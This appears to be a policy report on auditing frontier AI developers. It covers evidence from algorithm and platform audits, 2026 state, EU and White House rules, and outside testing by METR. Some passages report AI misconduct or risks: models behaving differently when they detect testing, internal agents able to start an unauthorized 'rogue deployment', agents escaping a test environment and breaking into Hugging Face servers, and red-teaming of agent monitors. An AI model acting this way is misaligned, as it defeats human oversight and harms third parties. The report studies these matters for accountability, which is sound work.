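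No auditor could verify from such tests that the developer's yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is below, say, 1 in 10,000. Supporting that claim from the track record would take about 30,000 firm-years without a catastrophe, and calculating the risk from how often the barriers fail would assume that the developer had identified every route to disaster. The auditor should instead report which barriers it tested, how often they failed, which known problems remain open, and which assumptions nobody has been able to check.

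## Do the findings carry over? Evidence from audits of algorithms and platforms

Evidence from audits of chemical plants and banks helps predict what audits will do at a software company only if the process that leads from an audit's checks to changes in behavior is weak at the same step, and the software company can respond as the plants and banks did.

Suppose firms in two industries each have to spend $100,000 to comply, and a reported breach costs a firm $1 million. Auditors visit every firm. They detect 80 percent of breaches in the first industry and 10 percent in the second, and in both they report one in ten of the breaches they detect. A reform like Gujarat's then raises reporting to nine in ten. The expected loss from cheating rises from $80,000 to $720,000 in the first industry, so firms there comply. In the second it rises from $10,000 to $90,000, which is still less than the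 cost of complying, so firms keep cheating. The reform made auditors equally honest in both industries, but those in the second still detected too few breaches to make firms comply.

Companies also differ in how they can respond to an audit. A factory may need months to install a filter, while a software company can write a repair once and send it to every customer. But a company can copy a trick for passing the test just as easily, as Volkswagen did.

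Even trials of the same kind of program often disagree. *How Much Can We Generalize from Impact Evaluations?* (Vivalt 2020) compared hundreds of studies of development programs and found that effects varied widely. Accounting for the studies' characteristics reduced the variation, so it makes sense to ask under which conditions a program worked. Programs run by governments also had smaller effects than those run by academics and charities. In Gujarat, the researchers themselves assigned the auditors, so an ordinary agency copying the reform should probably expect a smaller effect.

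### Naming face-analysis companies

In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results privately to the companies that December, then named the companies publicly in February 2018.

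In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the groups.

| Company | Named in first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
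| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |

A difference-in-differences comparison is impossible because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, when their gaps might have been twice as large. The two groups of companies also differed from the start. Buolamwini and Gebru picked companies with a large market share, whereas Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after learning that police were using its software.

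Other details also suggest that the audit caused much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, though lighter-skinned men had little room to improve.

The companies did not have the test photographs, but the published paper explained how to assemble a similar set. IBM assembled one and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 percent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. A standard can therefore safely use even an error rate as a target only if it defines which cases count.

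The auditors were independent of the companies, published results that named them, and measured something with a known right answer, but they could not fine anyone. Evidence from other fields would predict improvement here, because promptly publicizing a specific fault at a named company also improved workplace safety in the United States and reduced pollution in China. In the American study, neighboring companies that had not been named improved too. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still had large gaps six months after the publicity. This suggests that any warning effect on them was weak, but nobody can be sure without earlier measurements.

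These products are long obsolete, and what followed was mixed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms in 2019. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Raji and colleagues point out that the institute's regular tests had not measured such differences before Gender Shades, Buolamwini and Gebru's audit. In June 2020, during protests over racial injustice, IBM left the market and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling face recognition to the police, at least temporarily. The protests probably influenced those decisions more than the two-year-old audit did.

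### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer hires the auditor and must post a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city set no minimum.

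For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in late 2023. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers using identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

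The published results looked good, with 377 of 386 impact ratios at or above 0.8. But auditors told researchers that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits but not posted them. If so, the published results would mislead the public even if every auditor were honest, because employers decide which reports to publish.

An employer has a reason to withhold a bad report. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a bad ratio could help rejected applicants sue. If posting the report raised the chance of a $5 million lawsuit by 10 percentage points, the expected cost would be $500,000. Withholding it would be cheaper unless the chance of the city imposing the maximum fine for the whole year was above 91 percent.

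Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for published audits. By November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports, from about 2 percent of the 500 largest US companies. The city kept no central collection, and some employers or auditors replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address, so outsiders could not easily compare the reports.

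Missing data on applicants' sex and race also made the ratios unreliable. In the example with 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool had also rejected 20 women who did not state their sex. Counting them would lower the women's selection rate from 40 to 33 percent and their ratio from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that most audits reported no sign of a violation of the 0.8 rule of thumb, but that missing data could often have hidden one.

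The city depended mainly on complaints and received few. In June 2025 the head of the enforcing agency told the city council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources when the law passed, and would continue an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

That December the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective". City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75 percent never reached the right agency. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026)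 reports that the agency could have asked the city's technology office for help but did not consistently do so.

Evidence from other fields would lead us to expect this from a rule with no pass mark, few checks and little risk of punishment. The employers also chose their auditors, though the withheld reports suggest that this choice mattered less than it did in Gujarat. Publication made matters worse in one respect, because it made disclosing a bad result more damaging while a penalty for hiding one stayed unlikely. This evidence doesn't show whether the law reduced discrimination, because nobody has comparable figures from before it took effect and employers who post no audit reveal nothing about their tools.

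The agency agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that by November 2026 the agency had a new commissioner, a larger budget and more staff, and had made algorithmic decisions one of its priorities. These changes could help it detect violations and make penalties more likely, but employers would still decide whether the law covers them. Connecticut has since drawn on the New York law for its own rules, which start in October 2027 and require employers to give notice that they use such tools, but not to have them audited.

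### Yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has stronger penalties, requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor can't sell the platform other services related to the audit in the year before or after it. But the platform chooses the auditor, so a strict auditor may still lose the next year's audit.

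A platform that gets anything less than a fully positive opinion has one month to explain what it will do about each recommendation. It must also publish the report, but may remove confidential material. The European Commission, which enforces the rules for the largest platforms, receives the full version and can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

In the first reports, published in late 2024, auditors recorded that several platforms had failed to meet some obligations, so the auditors did not simply approve whatever their clients did. Large accounting and consulting firms auditing famous companies have more to lose from an obvious omission than Gujarat's auditors did. But nobody has rechecked the platform audits, so the number of breaches that auditors missed or excused is unknown.

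In December 2025 the Commission fined the social media company X €120 million, its first fine under the act. It objected to the misleading design of X's paid blue check mark, gaps in X's public archive of advertisements, and barriers to researchers seeking public data. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and published its preliminary findings in July 2024, before the first audit reports appeared. The fine therefore shows that the threat of punishment is real, but not that audits lead to punishment. In January 2026 the Commission opened another investigation, into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding functions of the chatbot Grok to its platform.

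The faults behind the fine were relatively easy to check. An outsider can search an advertising archive and see what is missing. The act also requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against broad risks to society, and it is much harder to judge whether they have done so. The fine fits the evidence on measurable targets, although one fine is a very small sample.

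The act's effect on conduct is hard to isolate because it applied to nearly all the largest platforms at about the same time. Researchers could compare platforms just above and below 45 million users, but there are few such platforms, and they report their own user counts.

### What differs at frontier AI developers

There are only about half a dozen frontier AI developers. This makes compulsory audits more promising, because auditors can get to know each company, as bank examiners do. But if developers choose their auditors, having so few clients available gives auditors a stronger reason to be lenient. An auditor with 100 equally valuable clients loses 1 percent of its revenue when one leaves, while an auditor with five loses 20 percent.

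*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine audit regimes, including the EU's platform audits. It found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in concentrated industries where risks were severe and claims were hard to verify. The paper recommends that public staff take a direct part in safety-critical tests that require inside access to a model, while private firms under public oversight check security and management. It estimates that this could take hundreds of public employees in the EU or the United States. The paper did not measure how effective any regime was, so its advice rests mainly on common practice.

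AI products also change within weeks, while a factory chimney usually stays in place much longer. If a developer replaces its main model every six weeks, a yearly test covers about one version in nine. That makes audits of individual models less useful than the factory evidence suggests. Fast change matters less for audits of security or of how managers approve releases, because these may stay the same through many versions. It can also make an audit more effective, because repairs reach users sooner. IBM, Microsoft and Megvii released new versions between 66 and 190 days after receiving the Gender Shades results. A regulator could require a new check after each major change instead of on a fixed date each year.

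Current measurements are weak, which lowers the prediction further. Each photograph in the face-analysis test had a known right answer, and New York's law at least had an agreed formula. For many dangers from frontier AI, experts don't agree on what to measure or what result would be acceptable, so a developer can choose a test that makes it look good. Raji and colleagues describe how the face recognition company Clearview AI used a civil liberties organization's method to claim 100 percent accuracy for all demographic groups. That method did not address legal complaints about how the company had collected its photographs. Laws on frontier AI can require an audit before anyone has solved these problems, but the result will probably be more like an audit of a company's risk plan than a measurement of chimney gas.

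Finally, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently without anyone at the company intending it, so an honest developer and an honest auditor could agree on a wrong result. This is the clearest reason to expect less from frontier AI audits than from audits in other fields. Fines, publicity and independent pay change people's incentives, but this error does not depend on anyone being dishonest. The auditor therefore also needs evidence from outside the test, such as records of the model's behavior with real users.

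## What laws and pledges require of frontier AI developers

By December 2026, three US states and the European Union had laws on frontier AI, and six companies had signed an accord with the White House. Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo a yearly outside audit and publish the report. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), calls this a move from transparency to verification, because earlier laws relied on developers' own reports. It is too early to know whether these rules work, but their texts establish who can punish a developer and what the public will see.

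### Yearly audits in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies in full to companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million the year before. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

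Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act in July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028. From then on, the developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has substantially complied with the Act, including by following its own framework. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, but does not have to judge whether the framework is good enough. This is a common gap in management-based regulation. The developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, but can forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises.

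The developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report has to describe the information the auditor reviewed, any material departure from the rules, and any recommendations, so readers should be able to spot a very narrow audit. Illinois's emergency management agency will publish a list of the large developers that have filed a yearly disclosure statement. The list will make it easy to notice when a developer on it posts no audit, whereas under New York City's hiring law, outsiders couldn't tell whether an employer with no posted audit was breaking the law.

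But the developer can make any redactions to the report needed to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must explain what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also get a redacted copy, and the Act still allows the redactions if they ask for access to the report. Another clause exempts unredacted reports in officials' possession from public records requests, so the legislature evidently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during a lawsuit. However, an Illinois official who has read only the redacted report may not know there are grounds to sue. By contrast, the European Commission receives the full version of each large platform's audit from the start.

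Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The grounds include skipping the audit, failing to publish the report, making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and breaking the developer's own framework. They do not include ignoring the auditor's recommendations, and the Act sets no deadline for fixing what the auditor finds. For example, the attorney general can sue if the auditor reports that a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework, but not if the developer ignores a recommendation to better supervise the staff who run the tests.

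### Publication without audits in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the model for much of the Illinois law. It requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on each new model before releasing it, but it doesn't require audits. A developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and how far they were involved with each model, and one that used none can comply by saying so. If its framework promises an outside assessment, however, skipping the assessment breaks the law, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

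In July 2025, a California Assembly committee amended the state's frontier AI bill to require yearly audits from 2030, which would give the young AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law did not include the requirement. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of later amendments.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with requirements close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the maximum penalty for a first violation, originally $10 million, is now $1 million, and that later violations can cost a developer up to $3 million instead of $30 million. The law takes effect in January 2027 and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to receive reports,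 including reports of serious incidents, which are due within 72 hours. Like California's law, it allows developers to redact what they publish.

California has since begun to regulate the auditors. According to CalMatters' summaries, *SB 813* (2026) requires the state to set up a system by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks, and to convene working groups on standards. *AB 1405* (2026) requires a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, auditors must register before selling or conducting any audit the law covers. The public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state can remove the auditor from the registry.

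Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, and AB 1405 has the auditor give the report to the auditee. But an auditor removed from the registry could lose all its covered business in California, which raises its loss if exposed (L in the auditor's inequality). Illinois penalizes developers but has no comparable penalty for a dishonest auditor.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, must evaluate those models and reduce the risks. They can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused at the time, but the Act still applies to companies that don't sign.

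The code commits signatories to having qualified outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. This testing is narrower than a full audit of the company. Signatories send their safety framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. They have to publish summaries only where that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

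The AI Office's powers are much stronger than the code's publication terms. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and to evaluate models itself or have independent experts do so. The Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The public will learn less from the European rules than from the Illinois audits, but developers face heavier penalties for breaking the European rules.

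### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that it calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether their AI systems work as the designers intended, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). This standard is weak because a system can work as intended and still help a customer carry out a cyberattack.

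The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review compliance.

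The auditor may therefore be in place a month before the standards are. The pledges are still voluntary, and no date is set for the auditor to finish. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31, even if an auditor had not yet examined anything. None of the dated commitments includes publishing the auditor's findings.

State law may give the accord a little force. California bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely announced a completed safety audit could face a fine. A company that wrote the accord's audit into its published framework would also have to carry it out. But a company that quietly let the audit drag on would probably break no law.

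### What the penalties are worth

| Rule | Who must be audited | Against what | Who sees the report | Who can punish | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | The Act and the developer's own framework | Public and state officials, with redactions | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | Nobody | No audit; developer must follow its own framework | No audit report; public sees the framework and model reports | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
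| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody; the laws regulate auditors | Standards still to come | The auditee | State agency, with referral to the attorney general | Removal of the auditor from the registry |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody | No audit; developer must follow its own framework | No audit report; public sees the framework and model reports | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
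| EU AI Act and code | Code signatories with systemic-risk models (outside tests, with exceptions) | The code and the company's own framework | AI Office; public sometimes gets a summary | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Designers' intentions; internal standards due in January | No commitment to publish among the December deadlines | Nobody | None |

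The state fines are tiny relative to the revenue of the companies they cover. The smallest developer that could face them has $500 million in annual revenue, and a $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of that. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million every 26 minutes. Its maximum EU fine would be $600 million, or eleven days' revenue.

Suppose this larger developer finds, just before a release, that it has not finished a test its framework requires. Waiting a week for the result would cost $50 million. An auditor is certain to come (p = 1), and has a 50 percent chance of detecting the skipped test (d) and a 90 percent chance of reporting it truthfully (t). The attorney general wins the maximum fine in half of reported cases. The expected fine is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $225,000. Even if detection, reporting and punishment were all certain, the developer would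 save $49 million by skipping the test. It would still save $40 million if California or New York restored the original $10 million maximum.

With the same probabilities and the maximum EU fine, the expected loss would be $135 million, and the developer would wait. But Europe does not require a yearly audit. If the chance of a thorough check were only one in five, the expected loss would fall to $27 million, and the developer would skip the test. Illinois has frequent audits but small fines, so the two systems could reinforce each other if the EU's AI Office reads the published Illinois reports and investigates conduct that also breaks European rules.

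The Illinois Act probably doesn't allow a court to count each day of a continuing breach as a separate violation. It sets a separate penalty of $1,000 "for each day" a developer fails to file its disclosure statement, but uses no such words for the larger fines. If the legislature added them, the $1 million limit could matter less and developers' incentives could change a great deal. A year's breach could then cost up to $1.09 billion ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 364).

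Publishing a bad audit report may cost a developer more than the fines. Basu reports that OpenAI was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If a bad report reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by just 0.1 percent, its owners would lose $1 billion, a thousand times the first-violation fine. Investors will react that way only if they think the finding threatens profits, and they can't react to a finding the developer has blacked out. The Illinois Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves other laws in force, so an injured person might use a published finding in a lawsuit under those laws.

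### The case for transparency first

Supporters of California's approach call it "trust but verify". Because developers know most about their models, the state trusts them to design their own precautions, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies ways to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, warns that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Disclosure is meant to solve this problem by producing evidence for better rules later. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, also considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

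The state of AI testing supports this caution. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, points out in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still very hard to build an evaluation that reliably measures what the assessor intends, and that experts don't agree on the main risks. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI. Its audits begin in January 2028, the same month California is due to have a system for designating verification organizations and a year before the registry. If legislators wrote a poor test into law now, developers might spend years learning to pass it.

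Voluntary audits could help in the meantime, because auditors would learn which documents to ask for and which tests give the same result when repeated. They would learn more if companies had to share the methods and the failures. But the companies that agree to the most thorough audits may already be the most careful, so good results from them would be weak evidence about the rest.

"Trust but verify" also requires someone to check what developers say. SB 53 bans misleading statements and protects employees who report dangers. Both help, but a fine for misleading statements won't deter developers if the state can't tell which statements are misleading. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment.

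Immature standards are a better reason to keep audits narrow than to forgo them. Even without agreement on how to measure the chance of a catastrophe, an auditor can already check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its models as it said it would, and reported incidents on time.

### The case for mandates

A voluntary audit is weakest when a company expects a bad result, because the company then has the most reason to delay the audit or narrow its scope. A mandate with a deadline removes that choice. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) quotes Pritzker as also arguing that states have to protect people because the federal government is "unwilling to step in". Illinois will accept compliance with a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule requires audits that are at least substantially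 equivalent, so a voluntary accord would not qualify.

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, compares AI auditors to the accounting firms that check company books, and notes that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also shows the limits of reputation, because the risk of losing it did not stop Andersen from approving the accounts. After Enron and other accounting scandals, Congress created a public body to inspect auditors.

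The most ambitious recent proposal is *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. He also wants the government to be able to block risky training, and wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He had signed the September accord but called it only "a start".

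Blocking training would be a far larger penalty than any state fine. If a new model would earn a developer $100 million a week, an eight-week delay would cost $800 million. But officials might hesitate to block training over a missed test or a late report, just as Gujarat's regulator rarely closed moderately dirty plants. Amodei's proposal would therefore work better if officials could also impose fines in ordinary cases, scaled to the seriousness of the breach and the size of the company.

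David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), meaning that an industry or its leading companies bend regulation to their own advantage. One way to do this is to support rules that large companies can afford more easily than small ones. A $5 million audit would cost 1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 0.025 percent for one with $20 billion. The revenue threshold in the state laws protects startups from this disadvantage, but not a rival that has just crossed it. Charging for audits in proportion to revenue would remove most of the large companies' remaining advantage.

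The waiting period is harder to explain as an attempt to hold back smaller rivals, because it would apply mainly to companies that already have a much stronger model. Developers can also capture a voluntary system, and can do so more easily than a mandatory one if they write the standards, choose the auditor and decide what to publish. The risk of capture is a good reason to keep developers from controlling the details of a mandate, but it is not a reason to leave the audits to them.

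## How outside testing of frontier models is done

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, outsiders will learn what happens inside a frontier AI developer mostly when the developer agrees to give them access. Outside testers include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what AI agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them. An agent is a model that uses software to carry out a task over many steps. Apollo Research, a London organization, concentrates on whether models deceive the people who train and use them. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test models. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US center access to major new models before release, although no law required it.

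Developers also bring in specialists and commercial firms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which works on biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture.

### Access, payment and permission to publish

Most outside assessments rely on public information and on products that anyone can use, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators who get more than that usually negotiate a separate contract with each developer, and the public rarely sees the terms. The developer can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the evaluator may publish.

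METR negotiated better terms for a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the reasoning the model writes out before it acts, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it hard to shut down. METR could not have concluded this by testing only public products, because the conclusion depends on unreleased models and on the companies' own monitoring.

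Under some earlier contracts, METR had to submit its reports to the company for approval. In the pilot, companies could decide which parts of their private information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report.

METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, though they let it use their models for free. Taxpayers fund the government institutes. Accenture is a business, and it and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

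### Four levels of assurance

Two favorable audit reports can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At level 2, the auditor needs more private information, relies less on the company's statements, and examines risks across the whole company. Auditors at level 3 would take still less for granted, and at level 4 they could rule out any significant deception by the company.

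In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the best current practice reached level 1. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and considered levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, who had no obvious reason to underrate their own work, although contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

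The difference between the levels matters most when a company has something to hide. If a developer has run ten internal tests and shows a level 1 auditor only the eight with good results, the auditor can analyze all eight correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. An auditor who can search the developer's records might find the other two.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Later in 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Faster progress would leave less time for safety work between models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They had access to information on the computing power used in training, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts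 for a future one, according to a METR passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. In the main calculation, an index combining scores from many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

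The access seems to have changed minds. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had barely changed. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of METR had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic had the right to redact private information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so the published figures are only part of the case for METR's conclusion. METR also warns that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so seeing it might not settle the matter.

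METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic privately put its central estimate just below two and said that this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording could be literally true and still mislead readers.

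METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. On November 10, five days after METR published the review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so the timing alone doesn't establish that METR's review prompted the announcement.

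This assessment had some features of level 2, because METR saw a lot of private data and asked a question about the whole company. But it covered only one kind of risk, and METR depended largely on Anthropic for the data.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

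On October 9, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers said in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

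OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders can't judge which account is right. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators, because they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. The researchers feared that the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. If employees stay silent, an audit is less likely to detect a problem.

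A developer could reduce this risk by allowing confidential interviews and by writing down, before an assessment begins, what employees may tell the evaluator. Clear rules would also help an honest developer prove that someone had broken them.

### Independence: partly met

In the auditor's inequality, V is usually the value of a client's future business. METR has no fee to lose, so its V is the value of future access, which may matter a great deal to a nonprofit that exists to assess frontier AI developers. METR openly acknowledges this pressure. It gave companies in the pilot the option to withdraw silently, contested redactions only when they seemed important, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

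In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Rules for accountants would usually treat some such ties as conflicts of interest.

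The objection about authority is right, but METR's record does not look like that of Gujarat's auditors, because METR has published unwelcome findings about a company whose goodwill it needed. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence that had appeared since. It later criticized the August report too.

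Nobody has repeated METR's work with the same private evidence, however, so outsiders can't tell how much it missed or left out. Commercial evaluators may be more tempted to be lenient. Accenture, for example, also makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Letting someone other than the developer choose the evaluator, as in Gujarat's reform, would address both problems.

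### Expertise and staffing: partly met

Evaluators have found problems the developer missed. According to METR, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents, with permission, and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

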